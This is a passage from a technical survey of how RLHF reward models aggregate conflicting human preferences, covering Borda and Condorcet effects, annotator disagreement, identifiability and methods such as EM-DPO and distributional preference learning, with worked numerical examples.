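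The proof uses the fitting equations from the failed triangle, which require each response's predicted win rate to equal its observed one. Let r be the fitted reward, and let f(t) be the average of σ(t − r(z)) over randomly sampled opponents z. Then f(t) is the predicted win rate of a response with score t, so f(r(y)) equals the Borda score of y. Since f increases with t, the response with the higher Borda score must have the higher fitted score. The sampling condition ensures that f is the same function for every response. If A were compared mostly with weak opponents and B mostly with strong ones, the same win rate would imply a lower score for A than for B.

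When annotators choose without noise, a response's Borda score is its percentile among the sampled responses, averaged over annotators. How strongly an annotator prefers A to B therefore affects the scores only through how many sampled responses that annotator ranks between them.

Suppose 60% of annotators rank A first, B second and C third, and the other 40% rank B first, C second and A third. A is then the Condorcet winner, the response that a majority prefers to each of the others, and it wins 60% of its comparisons with both B and C. But B wins 40% of its comparisons with A and 100% with C, an average of 70%, so the fitted reward model ranks B first. The fitted scores are 1.55 for B, 1.24 for A and 0 for C.

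A may also have the highest average utility. If the larger group values A, B and C at 10, 1 and 0, and the smaller group values them at 0, 2 and 1, the averages are 6.0, 1.4 and 0.4. The fitted reward model can therefore rank options differently from their average utility even when the majority prefers the option with the higher average in every pair, as Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove.

Whether choosing B is a mistake depends on the aim. B is nobody's last choice, and Halpern and colleagues describe the Borda rule as favouring compromises over responses with strong but narrower support. They also report the classic objection that the rule favours bland answers over distinctive ones. A developer might reasonably want compromises for political questions but not for poems, yet the loss function applies the same rule to both.

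The choice between A and B also depends on how often the sampling model produces C, although nobody ranks C first. If C makes up less than 20% of the sampled responses, A has the highest Borda score, and if it makes up more, B does. Adding paraphrases of C could therefore change the winner even if every annotator's preferences stayed the same. Halpern and colleagues describe a correction that gives less weight to responses with many close neighbours, but the developer has to choose how to measure the distance between texts.

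Annotators can also exploit the rule by misreporting their preferences. In the example, the 60% who rank A first could claim to prefer C to B. B's average would fall from 70% to 40%, and A, still at 60%, would win. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that the Borda rule is well known for giving voters this incentive.

They also prove that the fitted order matches the order of average utilities if deviations from those averages are independent across responses and share a distribution that meets a mild condition on its shape. Careless mistakes might meet these conditions, but lasting differences of opinion usually don't, since someone who dislikes one partisan answer will probably dislike similar ones.

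### The choice of pairs can decide the winner

The Borda result does not cover a study in which annotators always compare the same few pairs. Suppose three annotators rank the responses A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A, which is a Condorcet cycle. Each majority corresponds to a score difference of log 2 ≈ 0.69.

| Pairs compared | Score of A | Score of B | Score of C | Top response |
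|---|---|---|---|---|
| A–B and B–C | 1.39 | 0.69 | 0 | A |
| B–C and C–A | 0 | 1.39 | 0.69 | B |
| C–A and A–B | 0.69 | 0 | 1.39 | C |
| All three, equally often | 0 | 0 | 0 | None |

In each of the first three rows, the compared pairs connect all the responses and the scores reproduce the observed win rates exactly, so no statistic computed from those comparisons could reveal a problem. The scores in the first row predict that A beats C 80% of the time, although two of the three annotators prefer C. Only a direct comparison of A and C would show this. The choice of which two pairs to compare determines which response wins, and the person choosing may not realize it.

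### How likely cycles are

Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, calculate how often majority preferences contain such cycles. They require only that a reward give the higher score to the response the majority prefers in each pair, which is a much weaker condition than Bradley-Terry. If no pair is tied, such a reward exists exactly when there is no Condorcet cycle. The earlier example with win rates of 70%, 80% and 75% has such a reward, although no Bradley-Terry scores fit it. Any longer cycle contains a cycle of three responses, so checking for cycles of three is enough.

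Three responses can be ranked in six ways. In a simulation that randomly drew the share of annotators holding each ranking, about 6% of the draws produced a cycle. If at least three annotators each pick a ranking of n responses uniformly at random, the probability of no cycle falls exponentially as n grows.

Dividing the responses into separate groups of three shows why. Three annotators can rank three responses in 6³ = 216 ways, of which 12 form a cycle, so each group has a 5.6% chance of containing one. With 30 responses there are ten groups, and the chance that at least one contains a cycle is 44%. With 300 responses it is 99.7%. Cycles that run across groups can only raise these figures.

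Uniformly random rankings describe human judgments poorly, because they imply that half of all people prefer gibberish to a correct answer. Liu and colleagues therefore extend the theorem to the Luce model, which builds rankings by applying Luce's choice rule repeatedly. An annotator picks a first choice with probability proportional to each response's strength, then picks a second from the remaining responses in the same way, and so on. The probability of having no cycle still falls exponentially if all the strengths lie between two fixed positive bounds.

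This version is more realistic, but it supports a weaker conclusion than the word "impossibility" in the title suggests. Under the Luce model, the whole population's preferences between any two responses follow the Bradley-Terry formula. A single score for each response therefore fits the population perfectly, and cycles arise only because a small panel of annotators doesn't represent it exactly. If three responses have scores of 2, 1 and 0, a panel of three produces a cycle 1.1% of the time, and a panel of 101 almost never does. The constants in the theorem therefore depend on the number of annotators. They also depend on the bounds on the strengths, because when many responses share a limited range of scores, some must be nearly tied, and choosing the wrong one of those does little harm.

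The theorem shows that majority votes by small panels will contain cycles if the panels judge enough responses, but not that whole populations have cyclic preferences about chatbot answers. Populations made up of lasting groups can have such preferences, as the three annotators illustrate. How often they do is an empirical question.

### Reversing a unanimous preference

When every response has its own free score, the Borda theorem guarantees that the fit respects unanimity, because a response that everyone ranks above another has the higher Borda score. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) prove in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* that this guarantee can fail when the reward is a weighted sum of fixed features. For the logistic loss and each of a broad family of other convex losses, there are responses and annotators for which the fitted reward reverses a unanimous preference.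 Fitting with these losses also fails pairwise majority consistency, which requires returning the ranking that agrees with the majority on every pair whenever the model can express that ranking.

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) presents the proof and simulates its example. The responses A, B and C have two features, with values (2, 1), (1, 1) and (0, 0). Each has a near-copy whose first feature is 0.01 lower, and C's copy, C′, also has a second feature 0.02 higher. Sixty percent of annotators weight both features at 1, while the other 40% weight the first at −1 and ignore the second.

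Every annotator rates C′ 0.01 above C. The majority likes the gain in the second feature more than it dislikes the loss in the first, while the minority wants less of the first feature. Apart from tiny corrections caused by the near-copies, the logistic fit gives the first feature a weight of 0.27 and the second a weight of zero. C′ therefore scores 0.0027 below C, because the fit penalizes the loss the majority dislikes but gives no credit for the gain that outweighs it for them.

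The simulation varied the number of comparisons per pair from 5 to 2,000, with 30 runs at each size. The shares of runs that violated unanimity and majority consistency both rose with the amount of data. At 2,000 comparisons per pair, every run violated both. With little data, the estimated weights vary enough that some runs rank C′ above C by chance, and this becomes less likely with more data.

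Ge and colleagues propose an alternative rule that ranks responses by how many others they beat by majority vote (the Copeland rule), subject to two constraints. Some set of feature weights must produce the ranking, and no response may rank above one that everybody prefers to it. This rule never violated unanimity, and it satisfied majority consistency in every run with at least 100 comparisons per pair.

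This simulation shows that more data can make an aggregation failure more certain, but not that such failures are common, since it uses a single example built to produce them. In that example, the choice of method also made no difference for a policy that gives only the top response, because both methods put A first and the worse-off group fared equally badly under either. The theorem doesn't cover reward models whose features are trained along with the weights, as they usually are in practice. Halpern and colleagues report that Hollender and Kraiczy have since extended the unanimity failure to richer families of reward functions.

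### One label per pair

Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*, ask why reward models work well in practice if they violate such basic requirements. Their explanation is that most datasets have at most one label for each pair, so every observed win rate is either 0 or 1. The fitted reward then gives the highest score to the Condorcet winner if there is one. With one label for every pair, this follows from the Borda theorem, since a response that wins all its comparisons has the highest possible Borda score. (Its fitted score is infinite unless the training penalises large scores.)

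This result concerns the recorded labels, which may differ from what most people prefer. Suppose 60% of people prefer A to each of nine other responses. If a different random person judges each pair, A wins all nine comparisons with probability 0.6⁹, or about 1%. Otherwise, the labels contain either no Condorcet winner or the wrong one. A network that gives similar responses similar scores also combines their single labels into something closer to percentages, so the result's conditions no longer hold.

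When a dataset has several labels per pair, Xiao and colleagues propose replacing each pair's labels with the majority's choice before fitting the reward model. The fitted model then follows the Copeland rule and satisfies majority consistency. In the example where B won with a Borda score of 70%, A would now come first because it beats both B and C by majority vote. Halpern and colleagues note that many developers already process their labels this way.

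A serious drawback of the majority vote, however, is that it treats a 51% majority like a 99% majority. Whenever the majority preferences contain no cycle, the processed labels, like noiseless ones, determine only the order of the responses. Regularisation or early stopping then determines the gaps between the scores, and therefore the KL-penalised policy. In the example with two types, the majority vote turns A's 57.3% into 100%, even though B has the higher average utility. Whether that is an improvement depends on whether the developer wants to follow majorities or average benefit.

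### Richer representations expose more disagreement

Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026) argue in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* that giving the reward model more features, a possible remedy for the unanimity failure, has a drawback when annotators disagree. Two responses with the same representation, meaning the same features, must get the same score.

A reward model's excess loss over a predictor given every true win probability has two parts. The embedding loss comes from treating different responses as identical. It is the KL divergence from the true win probabilities to their averages over all pairs that the model cannot distinguish. The agreement cost is the further divergence from these averages to the probabilities that the model's scores imply. It remains above zero if no single score fits the averaged probabilities.

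The example with win rates of 70% for A over B, 80% for B over C and 75% for A over C shows both parts. If annotators compare each pair equally often, the best-fitting scores give these losses per comparison:

| What the representation distinguishes | Embedding loss | Agreement cost | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.135 | 0 | 0.135 |
| C from the other two | 0.029 | 0 | 0.029 |
| All three responses | 0 | 0.013 | 0.013 |

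A reward model that cannot distinguish A from B only has to fit their combined win rate against C, which is 77.5%, and a single score difference fits that exactly. The inconsistency appears only when the model can distinguish all three.

Dong and colleagues prove that as the representation becomes richer, a lower bound on the embedding loss can only fall and a lower bound on the agreement cost can only rise. They conclude that an intermediate representation can be best, but these bounds don't prove that the total ever rises, and in the table it falls at every step. If the richer representation contains all the information in the poorer one, as they assume, the model can ignore the additional information and assign the same scores as before, so its lowest achievable loss can't be higher.

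Their theorem also applies only to rewards whose predicted win probabilities are never more extreme than the averaged ones. They call this condition mild, but it excludes the best-fitting scores in the example, which predict that A beats C 82% of the time when the true rate is 75%.

They tested the trade-off on synthetic data and on three real datasets: ratings of jokes from Jester, rankings of sushi, and human judgments of chatbot answers from MT-Bench. For the real data, they used representations from two pretrained text encoders. As the number of dimensions grew, the embedding loss fell and the agreement cost rose. This is good evidence that finer distinctions reveal preferences that no single score can fit, although jokes and sushi are far from most uses of a language model. The total loss was often lowest at an intermediate number of dimensions. Since a model with more dimensions could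 have produced the same scores as one with fewer, that result probably reflects how they fitted or estimated the scores, not an unavoidable effect of richer representations.

The division is still useful for diagnosis. If most of the excess loss is embedding loss, a larger network could reduce it. If most of it is agreement cost, the developer needs to either use something other than a single score or deliberately decide whose preferences the score should follow.

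### How much annotators disagree in practice

In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, annotators agreed with one another about 73% of the time. This figure is not enough to tell whether they held different views. They would agree at that rate if they all shared one reward and every pair had a win probability of 84%, or if they were unanimous on 45% of pairs and evenly split on the other 55%, with each annotator always choosing the same response. More labels would average out the disagreement in the first case, where it is noise, but not in the second, where it is a difference between people.

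In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied why annotators disagree, using datasets in which several annotators had judged each pair. They sorted the causes into four broad classes: underspecified prompts, differences in style such as length or format, refusals to answer, and annotation errors. Most of the disagreements did not fit the usual assumption that disagreement is noise. Someone who wants a short answer and someone who wants a detailed one can both label carefully and still choose differently every time. They also found that standard reward models don't distinguish pairs on which all annotators agreed from pairs on which a majority outvoted people with other preferences.

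Siththaranjan and colleagues measured the effect of pooling when the source of the disagreement is known. In one half of Anthropic's dataset on helpfulness and harmlessness, annotators chose the more helpful response, and in the other half, they chose the more harmless one. A reward model trained on both halves isn't given the instruction that produced each label. The researchers measured how often reward models scored a harmful answer above a safe one on jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. They also measured how often each model agreed with annotators about which response to a harmless prompt was more helpful.

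| Reward model | Prefers the harmful answer | Agrees on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on helpfulness labels | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Trained on harmlessness labels | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Trained on both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Trained on both, with a cautious distributional score | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The pooled model still gives the higher score to a quarter of the harmful answers, probably because they are more helpful in the narrow sense of doing what the prompt asks. The last row uses distributional preference learning, which estimates a range of possible scores for each response instead of a single number. A helpful but harmful response gets a wide range, so judging it by the bottom 1% of that range penalises it. This nearly halved the rate of harmful choices compared with the ordinary pooled model, but lowered agreement on helpfulness by two percentage points.

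The estimated ranges also indicate how much of the variation in scores depends on the response itself and how much on hidden context. When each response's score was modeled as a normal distribution, the response accounted for 89% of the variation in the helpfulness data, 77% in the harmlessness data and 53% when the two were pooled. The drop in the pooled data shows that the method can detect this large, known conflict without seeing which instruction annotators followed. The percentages are less trustworthy, because the model treats the scores of the two responses in a pair as varying independently, although the same person judged both under the same instruction.

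## What to ask so that disagreement can be measured

Suppose everyone in one population of annotators is indifferent between responses A and B and picks at random. In a second population, half the annotators score A three points above B, and the other half score B three points above A. The two halves pick A in 95.3% and 4.7% of comparisons, so A wins 50% of the pooled comparisons in both populations. The developer cannot tell which population supplied the pooled labels, however many there are. This matters because either response will do for the first population, but any fixed choice is clearly wrong for half the users in the second.

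Adding more responses doesn't help by itself. *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* (Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis, 2026) considers annotators whose reward is a weighted sum of features. If half of them have weights w and the other half have weights −w, the two halves pick a given response from a pair with probabilities σ(t) and σ(−t), where t is its reward advantage under w. These average 50%, so every pair is tied, just as it would be if all the annotators were indifferent. To learn more, the developer has to ask a different question or keep a better record of the answers.

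### What pooled labels leave open

*What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) works out exactly how much a forced choice hides. In its model, an annotator shown a prompt and two responses privately answers A (+1), B (−1) or "neither" (0), which covers ties, refusals and responses the annotator finds incomparable. The average answer in the population is μ. The persistent disagreement τ is the variance between annotators' long-run average answers, so it excludes each person's random inconsistency. The share of private answers that are "neither" is α.

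If the interface forces a choice, the model assumes that annotators with no preference toss a fair coin. A then wins with probability (1 + μ)/2. Pooled labels therefore determine μ, but they restrict the other two quantities only by

α ≤ 1 − |μ| and τ ≤ 1 − α − μ².

Both limits follow from the fact that an annotator who would answer "neither" a fraction a of the time has an average answer m between −(1 − a) and 1 − a. Averaging this over annotators gives the first limit. Since |m| is at most 1, m² is at most |m|, and therefore at most 1 − a. The average of m² is μ² + τ, which gives the second limit. Saravanan and colleagues also construct a population for every combination within the limits, so the same data cannot give tighter ones.

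When A wins 70% of comparisons, μ is 0.4, and any of these populations could be responsible:

| Population | α | τ |
|---|---|---|
| Every annotator picks A 70% of the time | 0 | 0 |
| 70% always pick A and 30% always pick B | 0 | 0.84 |
| 40% always pick A and 60% have no preference | 0.6 | 0.24 |

A developer might reasonably average out the noise in the first case, personalise in the second and rewrite the prompt in the third. The assumption that undecided people choose as if by flipping a fair coin is also optimistic. If the undecided 60% in the last row always picked the longer response, and B was longer, A would win only 40% of comparisons even though everyone with a preference prefers A.

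### Asking the same person twice

Repeating a question to the same annotator reveals τ. Given the annotator, the two answers Y₁ and Y₂ are independent and both average m, so their product averages m². Over the whole population the product averages μ² + τ, and therefore

τ = average of Y₁Y₂ − μ²,

which is the covariance of the two answers. This needs no link function and no reward.

The same identity also gives τ in terms of disagreement rates, which are easier to use. Two answers of ±1 differ with probability (1 − average product)/2, which is (1 − μ²)/2 for two different annotators and (1 − μ² − τ)/2 for one annotator asked twice. The disagreement rate between annotators minus the rate within one annotator therefore equals τ/2.

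In both of the populations at the start, two different annotators disagree with probability 0.50. An indifferent annotator also contradicts their own earlier answer with probability 0.50, so τ is zero. An annotator with a three-point preference does so with probability 2 × 0.953 × 0.047, or about 0.09. The difference from 0.50 is 0.41, so τ is 0.82. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* reports that annotators agreed with each other 73% of the time. Repeating questions to the same annotators would have shown how much of the disagreement was noise. They would have agreed with their own earlier answers 73% of the time if it was all noise, and every time if it all came from persistent differences between annotators.

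Persistent disagreement measures how consistently people choose, which is only loosely related to how much they care. Increasing the preferences in the example from 3 points to 30 would raise τ only from 0.82 to 1.00. A high τ does not prove a difference in values either, since two people who read the instructions differently will also disagree every time.

The bigger problem is the number of labels. Saravanan and colleagues consider a developer who decides what to do by comparing τ and α with chosen thresholds. They calculate how many labels guarantee the right decision with probability 1 − δ when both quantities are at least Γ away from their thresholds. For a single question, the bounds are 128 log(6/δ)/Γ² ordinary labels, 32 log(6/δ)/Γ² repeat pairs or 2 log(6/δ)/Γ² labels with permission to abstain. At Γ = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, these are about 61,000 ordinary labels, 15,000 repeat pairs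 or 1,000 labels with permission to abstain.

These bounds are sufficient but very conservative. Under the usual normal approximation, about 400 repeat pairs are enough to estimate the average product to within 0.1 with 95% confidence. In their simulation, Saravanan and colleagues used at most 64 repeat pairs and 64 abstention labels per question, alongside 512 ordinary labels, to distinguish three kinds of disagreement. They could do this reliably only by combining all three kinds of label. But even 400 repeat pairs for one pair of responses is far more than anyone would pay for, so estimates of disagreement have to pool data from many prompts.

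Pooling across prompts takes fairly few labels if the developer wants only the average τ. For each prompt, one annotator answers twice and another answers once. The developer takes the rate at which the two people differ, subtracts the rate at which the first annotator's two answers differ, averages over prompts, and doubles the result. About 770 prompts with three labels each are enough to estimate the average τ to within 0.1. The average doesn't show which prompts are divisive, but the developer can compute it separately for, say, medical questions and poems.

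A more serious objection is that people remember what they said. The covariance identity assumes that the second answer is a fresh draw, but an annotator who recognises the question may repeat the first answer to look consistent. Whenever this happens, the product of the two answers is 1, so if it happens with probability ρ, the estimate of τ becomes τ + ρ(1 − μ² − τ). Memory therefore biases the estimate upward and makes noise look like persistent disagreement. For example, if indifferent annotators repeat their first answer from memory half the time, the estimate is 0.5 when the true value is 0.

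Waiting several days and mixing the repeats with other questions should reduce this bias, but a long wait also gives people time to change their minds, which biases the estimate downward. The order of the responses also needs to be random each time, because otherwise an annotator who always clicks the left-hand response will appear to have a firm opinion.

### Permission to abstain

If annotators have a third button for "no preference", the share who press it estimates α directly, and the difference between the shares choosing A and B estimates μ. The button doesn't determine τ, because a population that always splits 50–50 and one that answers at random may both never press it. Repeating questions determines τ but not α, because someone who has no preference but must choose will contradict themselves half the time, just like someone who is happy to answer but whose preference has zero strength.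 The developer therefore needs both the button and repeats to determine all three quantities.

An abstain button adds little time per question, but it reduces the number of strict preferences available for training. The method also relies on people abstaining because they have no preference, but a paid annotator may abstain because the responses are long. α combines ties, refusals and incomparable responses. These call for different remedies, so separate buttons would be more informative.

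Training can use ties if annotators record them. *TODO*, a variant of DPO, extends the Bradley-Terry model to include ties. The "ternary preferences" in its full title are three possible answers about two responses, whereas Chidambaram and colleagues use the phrase for choices among three responses.

### Choosing among three responses

We can tell the two populations apart by adding a response C, which both halves of the divided population place midway between A and B, and asking each annotator to pick a favourite of the three. Every pair is still tied overall. Indifferent annotators pick each response a third of the time. In the divided population, one half scores A, C and B at 1.5, 0 and −1.5 and picks them 78.6%, 17.5% and 3.9% of the time, while the other half has A and B swapped. Together, the two halves pick A and B 41.2% of the time each and C 17.5%. One anonymous answer per annotator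 is enough to show this difference.

Pairwise comparisons fail here because the logistic function has a symmetry that choices among three responses don't have. Weights −w lower a win probability below 50% by exactly as much as weights w raise it above 50%. Annotators with opposite weights therefore cancel in pooled pairwise data, and the data determine only what remains. For example, if the weight on a single feature follows a normal distribution with mean 1 and standard deviation 1, the 16% of annotators with negative weights cancel against another 16% with the opposite positive weights. The pooled win probabilities would be the same if all 32% were indifferent.

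The general theorem comes from economics. Two 1980 studies of the American car market, one by Boyd and Mellman and the other by Cardell and Dunbar, used a model in which each buyer has their own weights on a car's features and chooses by the logistic rule. Economists call this the random coefficients logit model. In 2012, Fox, Kim, Ryan and Bajari proved that, under certain conditions, the shares of people choosing each option determine the whole distribution of weights, without assuming a normal or any other particular shape. Chidambaram and colleagues apply this theorem to language models.

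The result holds under four conditions. First, there must be at least three options. Second, the distribution of weights can't have extremely heavy tails, so that its moments (the averages of the weights, their squares, their cubes and so on) determine it. Third, the features of the options must be able to vary freely in every direction around zero. This is hard to achieve with text, because nobody can adjust one feature of an answer while keeping thousands of others fixed. Fourth, an annotator's weights must be independent of what they see. Random assignment of prompts satisfies this condition, but data from a public chatbot generally don't, because users write their own prompts.

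The theorem also depends on Luce's rule, that removing an option leaves the relative chances of the others unchanged. Suppose C is a paraphrase of B, and indifferent annotators treat the two as one option. They would pick A half the time and B and C a quarter of the time each. Under Luce's rule, they would pick A only a third of the time, so the model that best fits their choices would be a population sharply divided between people who love A and people who hate it, even though none of them has a preference. Three-way choices are therefore most trustworthy when the responses really differ.

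### One answer each, or several

Chidambaram and colleagues write in their abstract that binary comparisons are insufficient with "finite user data and infinite users", meaning that the number of annotators grows without limit but each answers only a fixed number of questions. Their proof covers only the case in which each annotator answers one binary question. The conclusion doesn't extend to two answers from each annotator if the developer records that they came from the same person.

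In the example, suppose each annotator compares A with C and then C with B. Someone in the divided population picks A and then C, or C and then B, 70% of the time, because both choices reflect the same taste. An indifferent annotator does so 50% of the time. More generally, single answers determine the odd moments of the distribution of weights, and products of two answers by the same person determine the even ones. So under the other conditions of the theorem, two linked binary answers per annotator identify the distribution, just as three-way choices do. The two questions can differ, which also avoids the problem of annotators remembering their first answer.

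The annotator's identity is therefore probably the most useful thing to record for the effort involved. It requires no additional judgments, and developers who pay annotators usually have it already, though published datasets may leave it out. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion about policies. Anonymous comparisons can't determine the average reward across types of user, but even minimal information about annotators can bring a first-order improvement. With full feedback from each type, training converges to the best policy for that average.

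Recovering one person's weights is much harder than recovering the distribution. Chidambaram and colleagues show that the number of different pairs the person must judge grows with the number of parameters in the reward model. The calculation also requires that person's exact win probability for each pair.

Older work on mixtures of ranking models can seem to contradict both the positive and the negative results above because it makes different assumptions. It usually assumes a few types and a fixed list of items, with a separate free score for every item and type. Zhao, Piech and Xia proved in 2016 that complete rankings of three items don't identify a mixture of two types, while rankings of four items do. This is compatible with the theorem about three-way choices, which assumes many different sets of three, linked by shared features. First choices from a single set of three give only two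 independent probabilities, too few to determine the five unknowns of two types with free scores.

Zhang, Zhang, Loh and Liang showed in 2022 that pairwise comparisons generically identify a mixture of two Bradley-Terry models, meaning for all parameter values except a set of measure zero. With five items, the ten win probabilities outnumber the nine unknown parameters, so identification is at least arithmetically possible. The exceptions include two types with exactly opposite preferences and equal shares. The impossibility result of Chidambaram and colleagues still holds because it allows any distribution of weights. A developer who assumes exactly two types may be able to learn them from pooled pairs, but the answer depends on that assumption, and learning nearly opposite types will require very large samples.

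*Position*, a position paper at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, argues more broadly that when subgroups have conflicting preferences, pooled comparisons can't identify the joint posterior over the subgroups' sizes and preferences, whatever the sample size. A posterior is the range of beliefs that remains reasonable after seeing the data. If it doesn't narrow to one answer, the assumptions made beforehand determine which answers look most likely.

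The paper simulates two subgroups with opposing preferences over five attributes. A single reward fitted to both has weights close to zero. Its mean squared error is 0.008 for pooled predictions but 0.06 to 0.07 within subgroups, about eight times as large. If these are errors in win probabilities, they correspond to typical errors of about 9 and 25 percentage points. In a second simulation, the ratio of within-subgroup error to pooled error rises from 1.08 to 4.32 as the subgroups become more diverse.

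These simulations show how badly one reward can serve two groups while fitting the pooled data well. They give weaker support to the claim about identifiability, because a single reward would fail in the same way even if a two-group model could recover both groups. Of the four disclosures recommended in the paper, the most useful is a check of how much the estimated subgroups depend on the assumed mixture, because if the subgroups change with the assumption, the data did not determine them.

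### Finding the types: EM-DPO

Chidambaram and colleagues also provide an algorithm, EM-DPO, that estimates the types and trains one policy for each. It uses expectation-maximisation, a standard method for data from hidden groups, and alternates between two steps. The first step uses each annotator's answers to calculate the probability that the annotator belongs to each type. The second step updates the types' shares and trains each type's policy with DPO, weighting every record by the probability that its annotator belongs to that type.

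Suppose two types are equally common, and an annotator picks a response that the current policies predict with probability 80% for the first type and 30% for the second. After that one record, the probability that the annotator belongs to the first type is 0.8/(0.8 + 0.3) = 73%, and after three such records it is 95%. The algorithm needs a starting guess that distinguishes the types, because policies that start identical would give every annotator the same probabilities and stay identical. Chidambaram and colleagues start from an ordinary clustering of annotators, and they warn that the result is sensitive to this choice.

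They tested three-way choices on synthetic personalities with different tastes in self-descriptions, such as "act wild and crazy". Two of the three personalities had exactly opposite weights, and each simulated user answered one question. The table gives the accuracy for each personality:

| Method | Type 1 (30% of users) | Type 2, opposite to type 1 (30%) | Type 3 (40%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 53.2% | 51.2% | 66.6% |
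| EM-DPO, two options | 51.5% | 55.0% | 65.1% |
| EM-DPO, three options | 58.4% | 58.4% | 63.4% |
| Separate DPO for each known type | 76.0% | 77.3% | 71.0% |

The results agree with the theory, since the third option helps the two types that cancel in pairwise data. But the improvement is modest, and accuracy remains far below what is possible when the types are known. Part of the gain may also come from any choice among three options giving more information than a choice between two, and the experiment doesn't separate this effect from better identification.

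In a second test, simulated users from Britain, Indonesia, Mexico and Pakistan each answered 32 binary questions, with answer probabilities taken from opinion polls. This time the algorithm could link answers from the same user. Compared with ordinary DPO, EM-DPO's accuracy was 2.9 points higher for Britain and 1.3 higher for Pakistan, but 1.7 points lower for Indonesia and 0.7 lower for Mexico. It favoured the users' chosen answers by wider margins in all four countries. Both tests used simulated people who belonged to a few distinct types, as the algorithm assumes, whereas real tastes probably vary continuously.

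### Inferring a spread from ordinary labels

Distributional preference learning, from Siththaranjan and colleagues, tries to detect disagreement without asking anything new. In its simpler version, the reward model outputs a mean r and a standard deviation s for each response, and predicts

P(A beats B) = Φ((r_A − r_B)/√(s_A² + s_B²)),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. Another version gives each response a probability for each of several evenly spaced scores. Both treat the scores of the two responses as independent draws, although in the divided population the people who like A are exactly those who dislike B.

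This method cannot measure the spread in the two populations at the start. All the pairs are tied, so the means are equal and any standard deviations fit. The spread can be estimated only when the tested response is compared with others whose quality is clear. Suppose H beats L 99.8% of the time, while X beats L 70% of the time and loses to H 70% of the time. With equal noise for every response, the Gaussian link would predict that H beats L only 85% of the time. A large standard deviation for X accounts for the difference. If H and L have means of 4 and 0 and standard deviations of 1, X has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 3.7.

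The conclusion that people disagree about X depends on the model as well as the three observed win rates. The same rates could arise if X is in a language that many annotators read badly, so they partly guess.

Siththaranjan and colleagues tested the method on responses numbered from 0 to 1. Each response below 0.8 was worth its own number to everyone. Each response above 0.8 was worth either twice its number or nothing, depending on a hidden coin toss. The method correctly assigned high variance to the responses above 0.8. This is a favourable case, because four-fifths of the responses were uncontroversial and the rest could be measured against them.

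Their summary measure, r², divides the variance of the mean scores by that variance plus the average variance within responses. Multiplying every score by the same number leaves it unchanged, so it doesn't depend on the unidentified scale. It does depend on the assumed form, as the earlier figures for normal scores show when set beside those for categorical scores:

| Labels from Anthropic's dataset | r², normal scores | r², categorical scores |
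|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 0.89 | 0.63 |
| Harmlessness | 0.77 | 0.53 |
| Both | 0.53 | 0.41 |

Both versions put the three datasets in the same order, but their estimates of how much variation hidden context causes are much less trustworthy. For the same helpfulness labels, one version estimates 11% and the other 37%. The form of the scores matters even more in the tail. When responses were scored by the bottom 1% of the estimated range, a harmful answer came out ahead on 20.3% of jailbreaks with normal scores and 13.4% with categorical ones.

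*Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) also learns a scale alongside preferences, but it doesn't assume that the fitted scale recovers annotation noise. It shows that differences in response length can affect the scale even when the length-adjusted reward differences and the strength of preference stay the same.

### Two absolute questions

*Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* keeps the normal model and adds the two fixed thresholds described earlier, which it calls anchors. Asking about them amounts to rating each response bad, normal or good. If shares q₁ and q₂ of the judgments put a response above the low threshold t₁ and the high threshold t₂, and z₁ and z₂ are the corresponding points on the standard normal curve, then the response's standard deviation and mean are

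s = (t₂ − t₁)/(z₁ − z₂) and r = t₁ + s·z₁.

To see what anchors add to comparisons, suppose that each judgment includes normal noise with a standard deviation of 1, and the thresholds are −1 and 1. In all three of the following populations, A wins half of its comparisons with B:

| Population | A exceeds −1 | A exceeds 1 | Implied s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone values A and B at 0 | 84.1% | 15.9% | 1.0 |
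| Half value A at 1.5 and B at −1.5, the rest the reverse | 65.1% | 34.9% | 2.6 |
| Half value both at 1.5, the rest both at −1.5 | 65.1% | 34.9% | 2.6 |

Anchors separate the first population from the second, which pairs could not do. But they don't separate the second from the third, where nobody prefers either response and some people are just more generous raters. To separate those two, the developer would need to know which ratings came from the same person. The standard deviation of 2.6 is also wrong, since the actual value in the last two rows is 1.8. The normal curve fits any two shares perfectly, so the developer could detect the error only with a third threshold. For instance, the fitted curve predicts that A exceeds a threshold of 2 22% of the time, but the true figure is 15%.

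In the experiments, the anchors came from model scores rather than from annotators. The researchers scored each response with an existing reward model or with DeepSeek language models acting as judges, and placed the thresholds at chosen quantiles of those scores. The fitted spread therefore partly reflects how hard the scores are to predict from the response, which is different from human disagreement.

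The method generally produced better reward models. With one 3-billion-parameter model trained on MultiPref, a dataset with several annotators per pair, accuracy on the benchmark RewardBench was 71.7% with Bradley-Terry, 73.2% with the normal model without anchors, and between 78.4% and 82.1% with anchors. Using half the anchor labels reduced RewardBench accuracy only slightly. On another benchmark, PPE-P, Bradley-Terry scored 59.3%, higher than two of the anchored models, which scored 56.3% and 58.2%.

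Anchors also weakened the strong correlation between estimated means and standard deviations, as one would expect if they help the model distinguish quality from disagreement. The accuracy gains are weaker evidence for this. None of the comparison methods received the judges' scores, so some of the improvement may come from learning how a stronger model scores each response.

The table compares the questions by what they add to the pooled win probability, assuming that the annotators themselves answer them.

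| Question | Quantity identified | Main assumption | Burden on annotators |
|---|---|---|---|
| One choice between two responses, anonymous | Pooled win probability only | None | One judgment |
| Choices on two different pairs, linked to the annotator | Distribution of feature weights | Linear reward, logistic choice, varied pairs | No extra judgments if annotators already label several pairs; some loss of privacy |
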